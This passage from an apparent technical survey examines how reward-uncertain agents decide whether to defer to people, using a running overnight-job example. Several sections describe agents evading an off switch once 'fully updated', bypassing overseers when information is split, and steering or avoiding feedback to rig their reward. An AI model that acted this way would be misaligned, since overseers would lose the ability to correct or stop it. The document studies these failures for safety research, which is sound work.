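They also recall the well-known fact that an agent in an MDP that can't learn anything more about its reward function can replace all the candidates with their average without changing its behaviour. At even odds, the overnight agent therefore prefers A, worth 50 on average, to leaving the choice to the trusted person, worth 44.2. Deferring doesn't maximize expected reward at any other value of p either, because D always has a higher expected reward.

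### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game is an assistance game, a model in which an agent tries to maximize a person's reward without knowing the reward function. Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley has developed assistance games as an approach to AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI objects that uncertainty gives an agent only a temporary reason to defer, an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference.

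Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with an agent that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer runs for the off switch. The agent concludes that people want either red paperclips or yellow staples. If it guesses between them, it can expect half of the best possible result. Letting people switch it off is better if they would then achieve more than half of that result themselves. If a million theories were left, people would have to achieve only a tiny fraction of it.

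But the agent can instead evade the switch, find out which theory is right, and then act on it. If the agent is more capable than people, this works better than letting them take over.

The objection is that an agent has no lasting reason to defer to people. If their behaviour depends on the true reward function, the agent can learn the function by watching them and then no longer needs their decisions. If their behaviour doesn't depend on it, the agent gains nothing by deferring. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* makes the same point about the off-switch game, where an agent that already knows U has no incentive to wait.

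In one of several replies to Astral Codex Ten, Russell said that learning human values by a general method is far more tractable than writing them down, just as it is easier to write an algorithm for square roots than to guess the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that this is progress towards an agent with the right values, but said it is not progress towards one that people can switch off if it learns the wrong ones. Russell also maintained that the agent would let people switch it off for the reasons given in the original paper, since it starts from a weak prior and converges only gradually.

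*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites Rohin Shah and colleagues' more general argument for assistance games. RLHF uses one process to learn the reward function and another to act on it, whereas in an assistance game a single policy does both, so the agent can decide which questions are worth asking. This helps when there are still useful questions to ask.

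Other defenders argue that an agent that has learned the right reward function does no harm by ignoring a mistaken order to stop. They see the danger as a prior that excludes the right function, and treat deference as a separate issue. Their argument is reasonable if evidence eventually identifies the right function, but people want an off switch largely because the prior might be wrong.

Indistinguishable hypotheses weaken the reply further, because the agent may never identify the right function even if its prior includes it. The overnight agent is fully updated on H1 and H2 before its first night. An attempt to stop it is equally likely under both, so it learns nothing from the attempt about which is true. At even odds, it values taking A at 50 and letting the trusted person take over at 44.2. It therefore has a reason to resist, even if H2 is true and A yields nothing.

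### When each side sees something different

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber and colleagues allow the person and the agent to have different information. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files and the agent has code that might do it. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the agent knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

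| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code has a payoff of 0. If the agent always waits, the person should approve on version 2.0, where the average payoff from running the code is 2, and refuse on version 1.0, where it is −1. This gives an overall average of 1. Running legacy code without asking and waiting only with modern code raises the average to 1.75, because the person would have refused legacy code on version 1.0, where it works. So an agent that shares the person's goal can have a reason to bypass them, even if they are perfectly rational.

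The result is simpler when one side's information adds nothing to the other's. Always waiting is among the best policies when the agent has nothing to add, and never waiting is among the best when the person has nothing to add. In the overnight job, neither side has any information about H1 and H2, so both results apply. If the trusted person also maximized expected reward at even odds, they would approve A, and asking them would not change the expected reward. Deferring to the actual trusted person lowers expected reward only because that person chooses by custom.

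Between these extremes, giving people more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three operating systems, the agent always waits if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the whole number, the best plan is for the agent to run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the person controls fewer decisions. Letting the agent send messages can also make it defer less. In one construction, one extra message changes the agent from always waiting to almost never waiting.

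More information never lowers the payoff if both sides coordinate perfectly, but it can if the person ignores what the agent's decision to wait reveals. The agent may then prefer a less informed person. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice, but the examples show that a designer can't assume a better-informed overseer will have more control.

### Reasons to defer without an informational gain

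The trusted person's way of doing the job is acceptable in itself. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, handing over the job yields 5.8 less a night than taking A and 3.55 less than the 10% quantilizer, but it guarantees an average of at least 43.9 under either hypothesis.

Deferring to a person also has an advantage over copying them. The imitator that queries its demonstrator does so only when its models disagree, and otherwise copies what they predict the person would do. A person who is present can respond to circumstances that no model of them includes. For example, the trusted person who never takes B on the last night of the month will avoid it then, even if nobody has taught the agent that exception.

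People may also have a right to decide. H1 and H2 disagree about how much certain overnight events matter, and the owners may be entitled to settle that even if they have no better evidence than the agent. This reason to defer doesn't depend on how well they choose. However, an agent that maximizes an average of H1 and H2 will ignore it unless the designer adds it to the agent's goal or imposes it as a rule. If H1 and H2 are equally likely and letting the owners decide is worth more than 5.8 under both, deferring beats taking A.

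Another reason to defer is that the agent's list of hypotheses may be incomplete. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a third hypothesis, under which A yields −1,000 and the trusted person would notice the danger and take D instead. If that person allows A under H1 and H2, giving them a veto doesn't change the reward in those cases and adds 10.45 to the expected reward overall. As in the off-switch game, the gain comes from information, because the person's behaviour distinguishes the third hypothesis from the others. But an agent that has left this hypothesis off its list will calculate no gain from the veto, even though this is the case where the veto matters most, so the designer has to require it.

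### The value of waiting

Hypotheses that the present channel of feedback cannot tell apart may become distinguishable later. The owners might install a log that records the overnight events, or work out what they think about those events.

At even odds, knowing the truth is worth 80 and acting without it is worth 50. Suppose the agent can postpone a one-time choice at a cost of 3, and an answer arrives with probability q. Waiting is worth

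80q + 50(1 − q) − 3

which exceeds 50 when 30q is more than 3, so waiting pays if the chance of an answer is above 10%. The threshold is the same if the agent can keep waiting at a cost of 3 a night, with a chance q of an answer each night. It then expects to wait 1/q nights, at a cost of 3/q, for a gain of 30.

How likely an answer must be to justify waiting depends on the prior. If H1 has a probability of 90%, knowing the truth is worth 96 and taking A is worth 90, so the chance of an answer must exceed 50%. If the probability of H1 is above 95%, waiting is never worthwhile. The gain from an answer is largest when the probability of H1 is about 0.467, where it reaches 32. This is also the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve, because both are the expected loss from not knowing the truth under the least favourable prior.

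Waiting matters only if acting now would rule out options later. If the overnight job recurs and A has no lasting effects, the agent can take A tonight and change its behaviour when the answer comes. It can't rely on correcting itself later if A might destroy the only copy of a backup. The calculation also supports a pause but not indefinite obedience, because the agent's reason to wait ends when the answer arrives.

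### Agents that avoid asking

An agent benefits from a person's answer only if it treats the answer as evidence about something it can't change. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents for which the answer itself determines the reward function. Such an agent may try to influence the answer or avoid hearing it.

In their experiments, a robot on a small grid can collect money to the north or a stethoscope to the south. A "banker" reward function gives 10 for the money, and a "doctor" function gives 1 for the stethoscope. Both functions subtract 0.1 per turn. The robot can ask either parent which function is correct, and until it asks, it uses the average of the two functions.

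In one case, the robot knows that both parents would answer "doctor". Asking would earn it less than 1, so it avoids them and takes the money, for a nominal score of 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1). Under the correct function, this earns −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

The same design can make the robot ask pointless questions. When it knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it walks to its mother to hear the answer it already expects, and ends with a reward of 9.5 instead of 9.9. When it doesn't know what either would say, it asks its father because he is closer. If the mother's answer is correct, the robot's true average reward is 2.45, although it calculates 5.2.

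Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that limit this behaviour. A learning process is *unriggable* if no policy can change, on average, which reward function the agent ends up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's experience merely reveals those facts:

P(R | history) = sum over environments μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

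Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose an agent plays chess, a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. White and black each still have a 50% chance of being the side whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

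A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual. For example, the agent could maximize the reward function that somebody would have written down an hour later if the agent had not been switched on. The agent can still interfere with what the person writes, but interfering gives it no information about what they would have written. In the grid experiments, the counterfactual agent used the answer the mother would give under a fixed default policy, and it avoided all three mistakes.

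The remedy requires designers to settle a great deal in advance because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, a learning process that people can modify as it runs is almost certainly riggable. That fits poorly with deferring to people on the grounds that they have a right to change their minds.

An overnight agent with a riggable process would have an incentive to ask, since either answer allows a score above 50. But it would try to steer the answer toward H1, which allows 100, rather than H2, which allows 60. An agent that updates properly on an uninfluenceable process has no incentive to steer the answer, because it can't expect a question to shift its probabilities toward either hypothesis.

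### Asking before irreversible actions

Some mistakes can't be undone, so an agent can't learn about them by trial and error. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The agent can't tell which is which before acting unless it can ask a mentor.

Plaut and colleagues prove that asking only occasionally isn't enough in general. They divide the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other carries a slight risk, and learning the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. If each wrong step carries an average risk of one in 40,000,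 the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, whereas the mentor always avoids it.

If the mentor's policy comes from a known, learnable class, the agent can avoid this outcome by combining two methods:

1. A standard learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do, and occasionally asks in order to improve.
2. Before following a prediction, the agent looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took that same action. If there is none within a distance ε, it asks.

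The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check keeps each mistake small. For T steps and situations described by n numbers, Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks are then both at most

T^(−1/(2n+2))

Both go to zero as T grows, but slowly if n is large. Over a million steps, the formula gives about 3% for n = 1 and 53% for n = 10. For n = 10, it takes 10²² steps to fall to 10%. These are upper limits, so an agent may do better in practice.

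Plaut and colleagues extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in MDPs with irreversible actions. The agent's average shortfall from a mentor who starts in the same state goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks the mentor for help. But the result guarantees only that the agent will match the mentor.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that can outperform its mentors. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, so once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from anything new. Suppose it earns 0.9 per step and L is 100. It will reject a new plan that promises 1 per step if the plan has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to −100 per step. Whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes the next step. Mentors also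 take over at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, so that the agent can learn from them.

In the long run, the agent matches or beats its best mentor, to within any fixed margin, on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. When acting on its own, it also never causes a simple kind of event that a mentor has not already caused. Mentors need to know only a safe action, not how to recognize every catastrophe. The design is simpler than Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, and its guarantee includes a rate of learning, though that rate can be very slow. With one mentor, L = 10, a discount factor of 0.9 and a prior weight of 1% on the true environment, the proven limit on the agent's shortfall rules out no possible shortfall until about 40 billion steps.

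Neither guarantee would keep the overnight agent from taking A. The trusted person takes A one night in a hundred, so A isn't unprecedented. The Golden Handcuffs agent learns from observed rewards, which here don't reveal what happened overnight.

An agent without a mentor may still have the option to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that can either follow a policy that works well in familiar situations or abstain. If it always acts on the first round, its expected regret can be infinite. A cautious algorithm can make average regret fall towards zero when situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. But if every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to explore, and no algorithm can achieve this.

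## Whether the hypotheses can be measured on one scale

A person's best choices reveal neither the unit nor the zero point of their reward function, because shifting or rescaling the function leaves the best policy unchanged. Most rules for acting on several hypotheses still compare reward values across them. Armstrong's *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* raises this question of scale for any agent unsure of its own utility function. The overnight example has so far assumed that a point under H1 is worth the same as a point under H2.

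### Shifting and stretching H2

Adding 50 to every reward under H2 raises each option's expected reward by 25 at even odds and leaves all regrets unchanged, so averaging and minimax regret give the same answers as before. But the maximin choice changes from D to C, because the lowest rewards are now 50 for A, 0 for B, 60 for C and 45 for D. If the agent may randomize, the maximin strategy is to take A one third of the time and C two thirds, for an average reward of 73.3 under each hypothesis.

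Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem in *Inverse Reward Design*, where a robot plans for the worst of several reward functions. They point out that if the designer sets one option's reward to zero under every hypothesis, maximin chooses that option unless another beats it under all of them. In the overnight example, the agent takes C if rewards are measured relative to C, and A if they are measured relative to A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results from the average features of the training environment, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. Minimax regret is maximin with the best option's reward set to zero under each hypothesis, so adding a constant to all the rewards under one hypothesis doesn't affect it.

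Stretching affects more rules. If we multiply every H2 reward by 4, the expected rewards at even odds become 50 for A, 120 for B, 100 for C and 112.5 for D, so the averaging agent switches from A to B. The largest regrets become 240, 100, 100 and 60, so a minimax-regret agent that must pick one option switches from C to D.

For an averaging agent, multiplying H2 by k has the same effect as multiplying the odds of H2 by k. At even odds, the agent takes A if k is below 1.14, C between 1.14 and 1.5, D between 1.5 and 3, and B above 3. Two designers who agree on the probabilities can therefore still build agents that act differently if they scale H2 differently. Minimax regret is less sensitive to k here, since C remains the best single option for any k from 0.67 to 2.2.

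### Rules that need less from the numbers

An imitator takes each action as often as the trusted person does and never uses a reward, so it doesn't need a common scale. Handing the whole job to that person doesn't require one either, but an agent that decides for itself whether to defer has to compare expected rewards.

A quantilizer needs only a ranking of the options, so changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect its behaviour. But when the score is an average over hypotheses, the order depends on how each hypothesis is scaled. Before H2 is multiplied by 4, the 10% quantilizer takes C 90% of the time and A 10%. Afterwards, the ranking is B, D, C, A, and it takes B 90% of the time and D 10%. The limit on how much the quantilizer can raise any action's probability still holds.

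How much a KL penalty matters depends even on the common scale of the rewards. Multiplying both hypotheses by 4 has the same effect as dividing the penalty's strength by 4.

### Feedback that carries a scale

Some feedback records how strongly people prefer one thing to another, not just which one they prefer. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm given only which response people prefer can always find the best language model. In such data, correcting dangerous medical advice and correcting a spelling mistake each count as one win, so the data don't show which matters more.

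Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for each improvement. Five labelers gave more than 25,000 such answers, which took roughly 6–10% longer than simple comparisons. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices alone. The method assumes that a dollar is worth the same at every point, and the labelers did not have to pay the amounts they stated. To compare labelers, Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each person's answers by the standard deviation of those answers, but this already assumes that everyone's preferences are about equally strong.

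Feedback can also be a ratio. Lazzati and Metelli, for example, allow feedback that an action's reward is 80% of the return of some run. This fixes the zero point, since adding a constant would generally change the ratio, but it does not fix the unit.

Noise in a person's choices can also reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another. The Bradley–Terry model has the same form as Lang and colleagues' model of an evaluator, but uses the rewards R(x) and R(y) of the two options directly. If someone chooses x over y 90% of the time, β[R(x) − R(y)] is about 2.2. But choice frequencies determine only the product of β and the difference in reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that doubling a person's noise has the same effect as halving every difference in reward; either change turns 90% correct answers into 75%.

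Many systems set β to 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists this among the assumptions that lead to the Bradley–Terry model. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, instead estimate β, and separate it from a user's reward weights by requiring the weights to add up to 1. They first standardize each reward by its mean and standard deviation, so the weights refer to a scale they have already chosen. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) describes a payment scheme in which people's responses to known payments reveal β.

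Knowing β still isn't enough if the noise in people's choices doesn't depend on what is at stake. Nearly everybody would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over one with it, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. As Whitfill and Slocum observe, the model then treats the two improvements as equally important. According to *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), if preferences don't fit the model, the fitted reward also depends on which pairs people compared. Scores from one task may not be comparable with scores from another. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats its fitted scores as relative to a single task and standardizes them before using them as rewards.

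Bradley–Terry comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, because the formula uses only differences between rewards. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models on the same comparisons. Each model could add a different constant to its rewards for each prompt and still fit the data equally well, so the lowest score among the models, which worst-case methods rely on, would be meaningless. To fix this, they added a small penalty that pulls the two rewards in each compared pair towards a sum of zero.

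### A scale from what the hypotheses share

H1 and H2 differ only about events that the morning report omits, so they agree about everything in it. Suppose the penalty for a late report is 10 points under both. A designer can use this penalty as a common unit, and the table's numbers can then be compared without rescaling. If the penalty were 10 under H1 and 2.5 under H2, the designer would multiply H2's numbers by 4 to match, and the averaging agent would choose B.

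Philosophers call the same difficulty the problem of intertheoretic comparison. Someone unsure which moral theory is right may want to average over the theories, which requires a common unit. A commenter on Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests giving one dollar the same value under every theory. The commenter concedes that this goes wrong for a theory that gives money little value, and proposes using a small share of everything the agent owns instead. Armstrong objects that the value of one more dollar is a local property, so two very similar theories can get very different weights.

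The choice of shared unit can also decide the outcome. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example of total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism, which divides the total by the number of people. If the two theories are set to count equally in a world of one person, total utilitarianism determines almost every real decision about population size, whereas average utilitarianism does if they are set to count equally in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people. The shared unit looks more reasonable for H1 and H2, since lateness is an ordinary part of the job and both hypotheses describe it the same way. It still depends on the designer's judgement that a late report matters equally whichever hypothesis is true.

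### Statistical normalization

If the hypotheses share no unit, a designer can rescale each one by some measure of how much its rewards vary. The table shows what each method gives for the overnight job when the hypotheses are equally likely. "Average" means the plain average of the four options.

| Quantity made equal | Under H1 | Under H2 | Factor for H2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1 | A |
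| Average minus worst | 51.25 | 35 | 1.46 | C |
| Standard deviation | 35.8 | 22.1 | 1.62 | D |
| Best minus worst (range) | 100 | 60 | 1.67 | D |
| Best minus average | 48.75 | 25 | 1.95 | D |
| Best minus trusted person | 55.5 | 16.1 | 3.45 | B |

Each of the four options ranks first under at least one method. Armstrong notes that all methods that normalize each hypothesis separately agree when the hypotheses are exact mirror images, but H1 and H2 are not.

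MacAskill and colleagues favour equalizing the variance, or equivalently the standard deviation, so that equally probable theories have equal influence on the decision. They treat each theory as a point in a space with one axis per option. A theory that values all options equally has no influence, and a theory's distance from the nearest such point is proportional to its standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances. This argument depends on using Euclidean distance. Measuring distance by the largest single difference would support equalizing the range instead. They also argue that a tiny increase in any theory's probability should improve the decision equally by that theory's own standard, which again leads to equal variance.

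They reject the range because it ignores everything between the best and worst options. Their example is Sophie, who is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% sure that lying is absolutely wrong. Matching the ranges makes one lie as bad as ten billion lives of agony, so Sophie shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door even to save her family.

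Armstrong, who worked with them on the problem, views the range more favourably than they do. Splitting an option into several equivalent versions changes the variance but not the range. In the overnight job, five equivalent versions of A would lower the variance factor to just under 1.5, and the agent would switch from D to C. The designer can avoid this by giving the five versions the combined weight of one option, but then has to decide how to weight the options. Variance can also change when the agent learns an irrelevant detail before acting, such as the colour of some ink. A policy can then choose separately for each colour, and averaging over the separate choices reduces the variance without changing the range. In a follow-up post, Armstrong finds that the range is the only one of five methods to satisfy all the properties the post considers.

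With either method, adding a terrible option that no one would take can change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent could also wipe the disks, which is worth 0 under H1 and −200 under H2. Both methods would then lower the factor for H2 to about 0.4, and the agent would switch from D to A.

Armstrong describes the gap between the best and the average policy as how much an agent would give up to learn its own utility function, if it would otherwise act at random. MacAskill and colleagues object that this measure treats a theory with a few terrible options differently from its mirror image with a few excellent ones. Using the trusted person as the default makes the measure more realistic but adds a problem. H2 gets a large factor because the person already does fairly well under it. If the person did almost as well as possible under H2, the factor would be enormous, even though almost nothing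 more could be gained.

*MORAL* (2022) divides each reward function by the size of the demonstrator's return, which requires the reward function to have a meaningful zero. In the overnight job, this method gives H2 a factor of 1.01, but if we first subtract 30 from every H2 reward, the factor becomes 3.2 and the agent takes B. The method is safer in *MORAL* itself, because *MORAL* then uses people's preferences to learn how to weight the reward functions.

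A designer must also choose the set of decisions over which to normalize. MacAskill and colleagues prove that normalizing each decision separately can produce cycles. With only two options, this method gives every theory's preference the same strength before weighting it by the theory's probability. If one theory has a probability of 40% and ranks three options Z, Y, X from best to worst, and two others have 30% each and rank them X, Z, Y and Y, X, Z, then in pairwise choices Y beats X, Z beats Y, and X beats Z. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to normalize over all the decisions the agent might face, which also lets a decision matter more under one theory than under another, but they admit this is much harder to do in practice.

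A more basic objection is that one hypothesis may really involve higher stakes than the other. If the overnight events matter less under H2 than under H1, equalizing the two variances discards this information. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say has any bearing on how the theories actually compare.

### Voting and bargaining

Ecoffet and Lehman tried replacing the average with a vote in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020). In Nash voting, a separate learner represents each theory and spends a fixed budget on votes for or against actions. The agent weights the votes by the theories' probabilities and takes the action with the highest total. The scale of a theory's rewards no longer matters because all budgets are equal.

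In a single decision, though, each learner puts its whole budget on its favourite option. The overnight agent would take A if H1 were at 51% and B if H1 were at 49%, and would never take C or D. Ecoffet and Lehman found this in a grid-world version of the trolley problem. One theory favoured pushing a man onto the tracks, another favoured doing nothing, and diverting the trolley was a compromise. Apart from minor artifacts, Nash voting never chose the compromise. Its choice also didn't depend on how many lives were at stake, unless the same budget had to cover a later decision with unknown stakes.

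Their alternative, variance voting, averages over the theories after equalizing their variance across the situations the agent meets. It did find the compromise and respond to the stakes, but adding a "doomsday" action that neither theory would ever choose changed many decisions from diverting the trolley to doing nothing.

Nash bargaining is another way to avoid needing a common scale. It starts from a default policy, calculates each policy's gain over the default under each hypothesis, and picks the policy with the largest product of gains. Multiplying H2 by 4 multiplies every product by 4, and adding a constant to H2 raises or lowers the default by the same amount, so neither changes the choice. With the trusted person as the default, the overnight agent takes D about 96% of the time and C about 4%. If the default is to leave the job undone, worth 0 under both hypotheses, it takes C 75%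 of the time and D 25%. The designer therefore has to justify the default, but doesn't need an exchange rate between H1 and H2.

People may also be able to supply the exchange rate directly. Ecoffet and Lehman mention asking experts what to do under moral uncertainty and inferring a common scale from their answers. The company's owners could read descriptions of H1 and H2, suppose that each is equally likely, and pick an option. If they average over the hypotheses, choosing C implies a factor between 1.14 and 1.5, and choosing D implies one between 1.5 and 3. The owners can answer without evidence that separates the hypotheses, because they are judging only how much the overnight events would matter. But one answer isn't enough to tell whether an owner picked D because they dislike risk or because they place a higher value on H2's rewards.

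## What caution costs in usefulness

If a point under H1 is again worth a point under H2, the results of the six rules are directly comparable:

| Rule | Reward under H1, H2 | Largest regret | Guarantee | Assumption it can't do without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward at even odds (A) | 100, 0 | 60 | The highest average under the chosen prior | The prior, and a common unit |
| Maximin (D) | 45, 45 | 55 | At least 45 under every listed hypothesis | The true reward function is on the list, and each function's zero means the same thing |
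| Minimax regret (A 20%, C 80%) | 68, 28 | 32 | Average regret of at most 32 under every listed hypothesis | The true reward function is on the list, and a common unit |
| Imitation | 44.5, 43.9 | 55.5 | The person's own average, under any reward function | The person behaves acceptably and the copy is accurate |
| 10% quantilizer | 64, 31.5 | 36 | For any single choice, at most ten times the person's expected cost | The person seldom does serious harm |
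| Deference | Imitation less the cost of asking | 55.5 plus the cost of asking | A person decides, using whatever they notice on the night | The person is available and chooses acceptably |

D scores higher than imitation and deference under both hypotheses, by 0.5 points under H1 and 1.1 under H2, before subtracting any penalty for asking. Choosing imitation or deference instead means accepting that small loss in exchange for not depending on the list of hypotheses.

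None of the other four policies dominates another, so switching between them improves the result under one hypothesis and worsens it under the other. Moving from the quantilizer to the minimax-regret mixture gains 4 under H1 and loses 3.5 under H2. As the agent becomes more cautious about H2, it loses more under H1 for each unit it gains under H2. Going from A to C loses 40 under H1 and gains 35 under H2, C to D loses 15 and gains 10, and D to B loses 45 and gains 15.

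The quantilizer avoids waste partly by luck, because its top 10% happens to contain only A and C. When q is 50%, it also includes D and averages 52.1 under H1 and 40.1 under H2. A mixture of only C and D could also average 52.1 under H1, with a slightly higher 40.3 under H2.

If H1 has a probability of 50%, average reward is lower than A's by 2 for minimax regret, 2.25 for the quantilizer, 5 for maximin and 5.8 for imitation. If H1 has a probability of 90%, the shortfalls are 26, 29.25, 45 and 45.6. The loss from caution therefore depends on the probability of H1, which feedback can't supply.

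### What a better worst case costs

Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, measured the tradeoff on a maintenance problem where only the costs are uncertain. At each stage, the owner either replaces a machine at a known price or keeps running it. The running cost has a best estimate and a range around it. As the machine wears out, the estimate rises and the range widens.

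The policy that does best on the estimates costs about 16.8 in total, or 29.3 if every running cost is at the top of its range. The most cautious policy costs about 18.8 on the estimates and 25.7 at worst, so it raises the expected cost and lowers the worst-case cost by about 12% each. Xu and Mannor's algorithm also finds all the efficient policies in between, so the owner can compare them before choosing. This problem is simpler than the overnight one because high running costs are the worst case for every policy. In the overnight problem, the worst case is H2 for A and H1 for B.

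The terms can be much poorer. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, studied a similar machine with uncertain transition probabilities instead of uncertain rewards. They scaled returns so that the ordinary policy earned 100 on the best estimate, then let an adversary alter the probabilities separately in each state:

| Largest error in any probability | Robust policy, best estimate | Ordinary policy, worst case | Robust policy, worst case |
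|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.28 | 91.74 | 91.90 |
| 0.07 | 98.53 | 88.56 | 89.09 |
| 0.09 | 97.81 | 85.46 | 86.62 |

In the last row, the robust policy gives up 2.19 to raise the worst case by 1.16. It also averaged 95.8, against 97.6 for the ordinary policy, when the researchers drew 10,000 random sets of probabilities within the same margin of error.

The same method achieved a better trade-off in a second problem, where a doctor chooses drug doses. With errors of up to 0.09, it raised the worst case from 31.5 to 38.7 and lost roughly 7 on the best estimate. Planning with an alternative uncertainty set, in which a few shared factors drive all the transitions, also lost about 7 but raised its worst case by less than 1. On the machine problem, that alternative set produced the ordinary policy, so there was no loss. The loss from robustness thus depends on the task, how the designer defines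 the set, and the set's size. For very small sets, the loss disappears. When Derman and colleagues shrank the uncertainty in a maze, the robust values of states converged to the ordinary ones.

Caution can also lead to randomized policies, and these figures don't measure the difficulty of using them. On the machine problem, Goyal and Grand-Clément's cautious policies were all randomized when the adversary acted separately in each state, and the two researchers consider such policies hard to interpret and carry out. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* raises the same difficulty for medicine, where a doctor would have to explain why a random number generator helped choose the treatment. The overnight agent's owners would have to give a similar explanation if it used the minimax-regret mixture or the quantilizer, since both choose partly at random.

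### Setting the balance in advance

A designer who finds both the average and the worst case too extreme can ask for a weighted combination. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, infer a probability distribution over reward functions from demonstrations or past data, and then choose the policy that maximizes

λ × (average reward) + (1 − λ) × CVaR

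CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. The agent considers only the overall average when λ is 1 and only CVaR when λ is 0. If the transition probabilities are known, a linear program finds the best policy. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous tasks with unknown dynamics.

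In the overnight example at even odds, the worst 5% of cases all fall under whichever hypothesis is worse for the policy, so CVaR equals the worst-case reward. The agent takes D if λ is below 0.8, C if it is between 0.8 and about 0.933, and A above that. Among those three options, it makes the same choice as an averaging agent that gives H1 a probability of λ/2. Choosing λ therefore amounts to choosing a prior, and no feedback will correct that choice.

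Brown and colleagues tested the method on a factory machine with four stages of wear. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost. Leaving them alone is cheaper on average but occasionally very expensive, increasingly so as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 possible cost functions and varied λ. The agent that considered only the average never replaced parts, while the one that considered only the worst 1% always replaced them in the last stage and sometimes in the second and third. At intermediate values of λ, giving up a little average reward greatly improved reward in the worst cases, as one would hope when the uncertain cost has such a long tail.

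In their second test, an agent saw one demonstration of a walk across white squares that avoided red ones. The demonstration did not show how bad red was, or what to do in a corner the demonstrator never visited. A fully cautious agent crossed one red square, because the detour was long and white squares were also costly under some of the inferred reward functions. When the researchers instead measured its reward relative to the demonstrator's, it avoided red entirely. This version had a better average and a better tail than two earlier methods, one that planned for the worst case and one that planned for the average.

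This comparison favors the new method because it scored every method on the same 2,000 reward functions that the new method had optimized for. It shows that the method makes the trade efficiently when the distribution is right, but it doesn't test what happens when the true reward function is missing from it.

### Avoiding the lava and the gold

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward function a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants. Their invented designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps of dirt and grass, and the robot later meets lava. They assume that

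P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned by the resulting behaviour in training)

where β measures how good Alice is at her job. Since the training maps had no lava, a function that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot therefore can't rule out either, however carefully Alice worked. It draws a sample of reward functions that fit and plans for the worst of them.

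On test maps with 5% lava, a robot that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava, while the cautious robot reliably avoided it. The cautious robot still usually avoided lava when the researchers removed the lava label and gave it only 50 raw sensor readings per square. It did worse when Alice had defined the reward through a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, because the classifier sometimes classified lava as a target.

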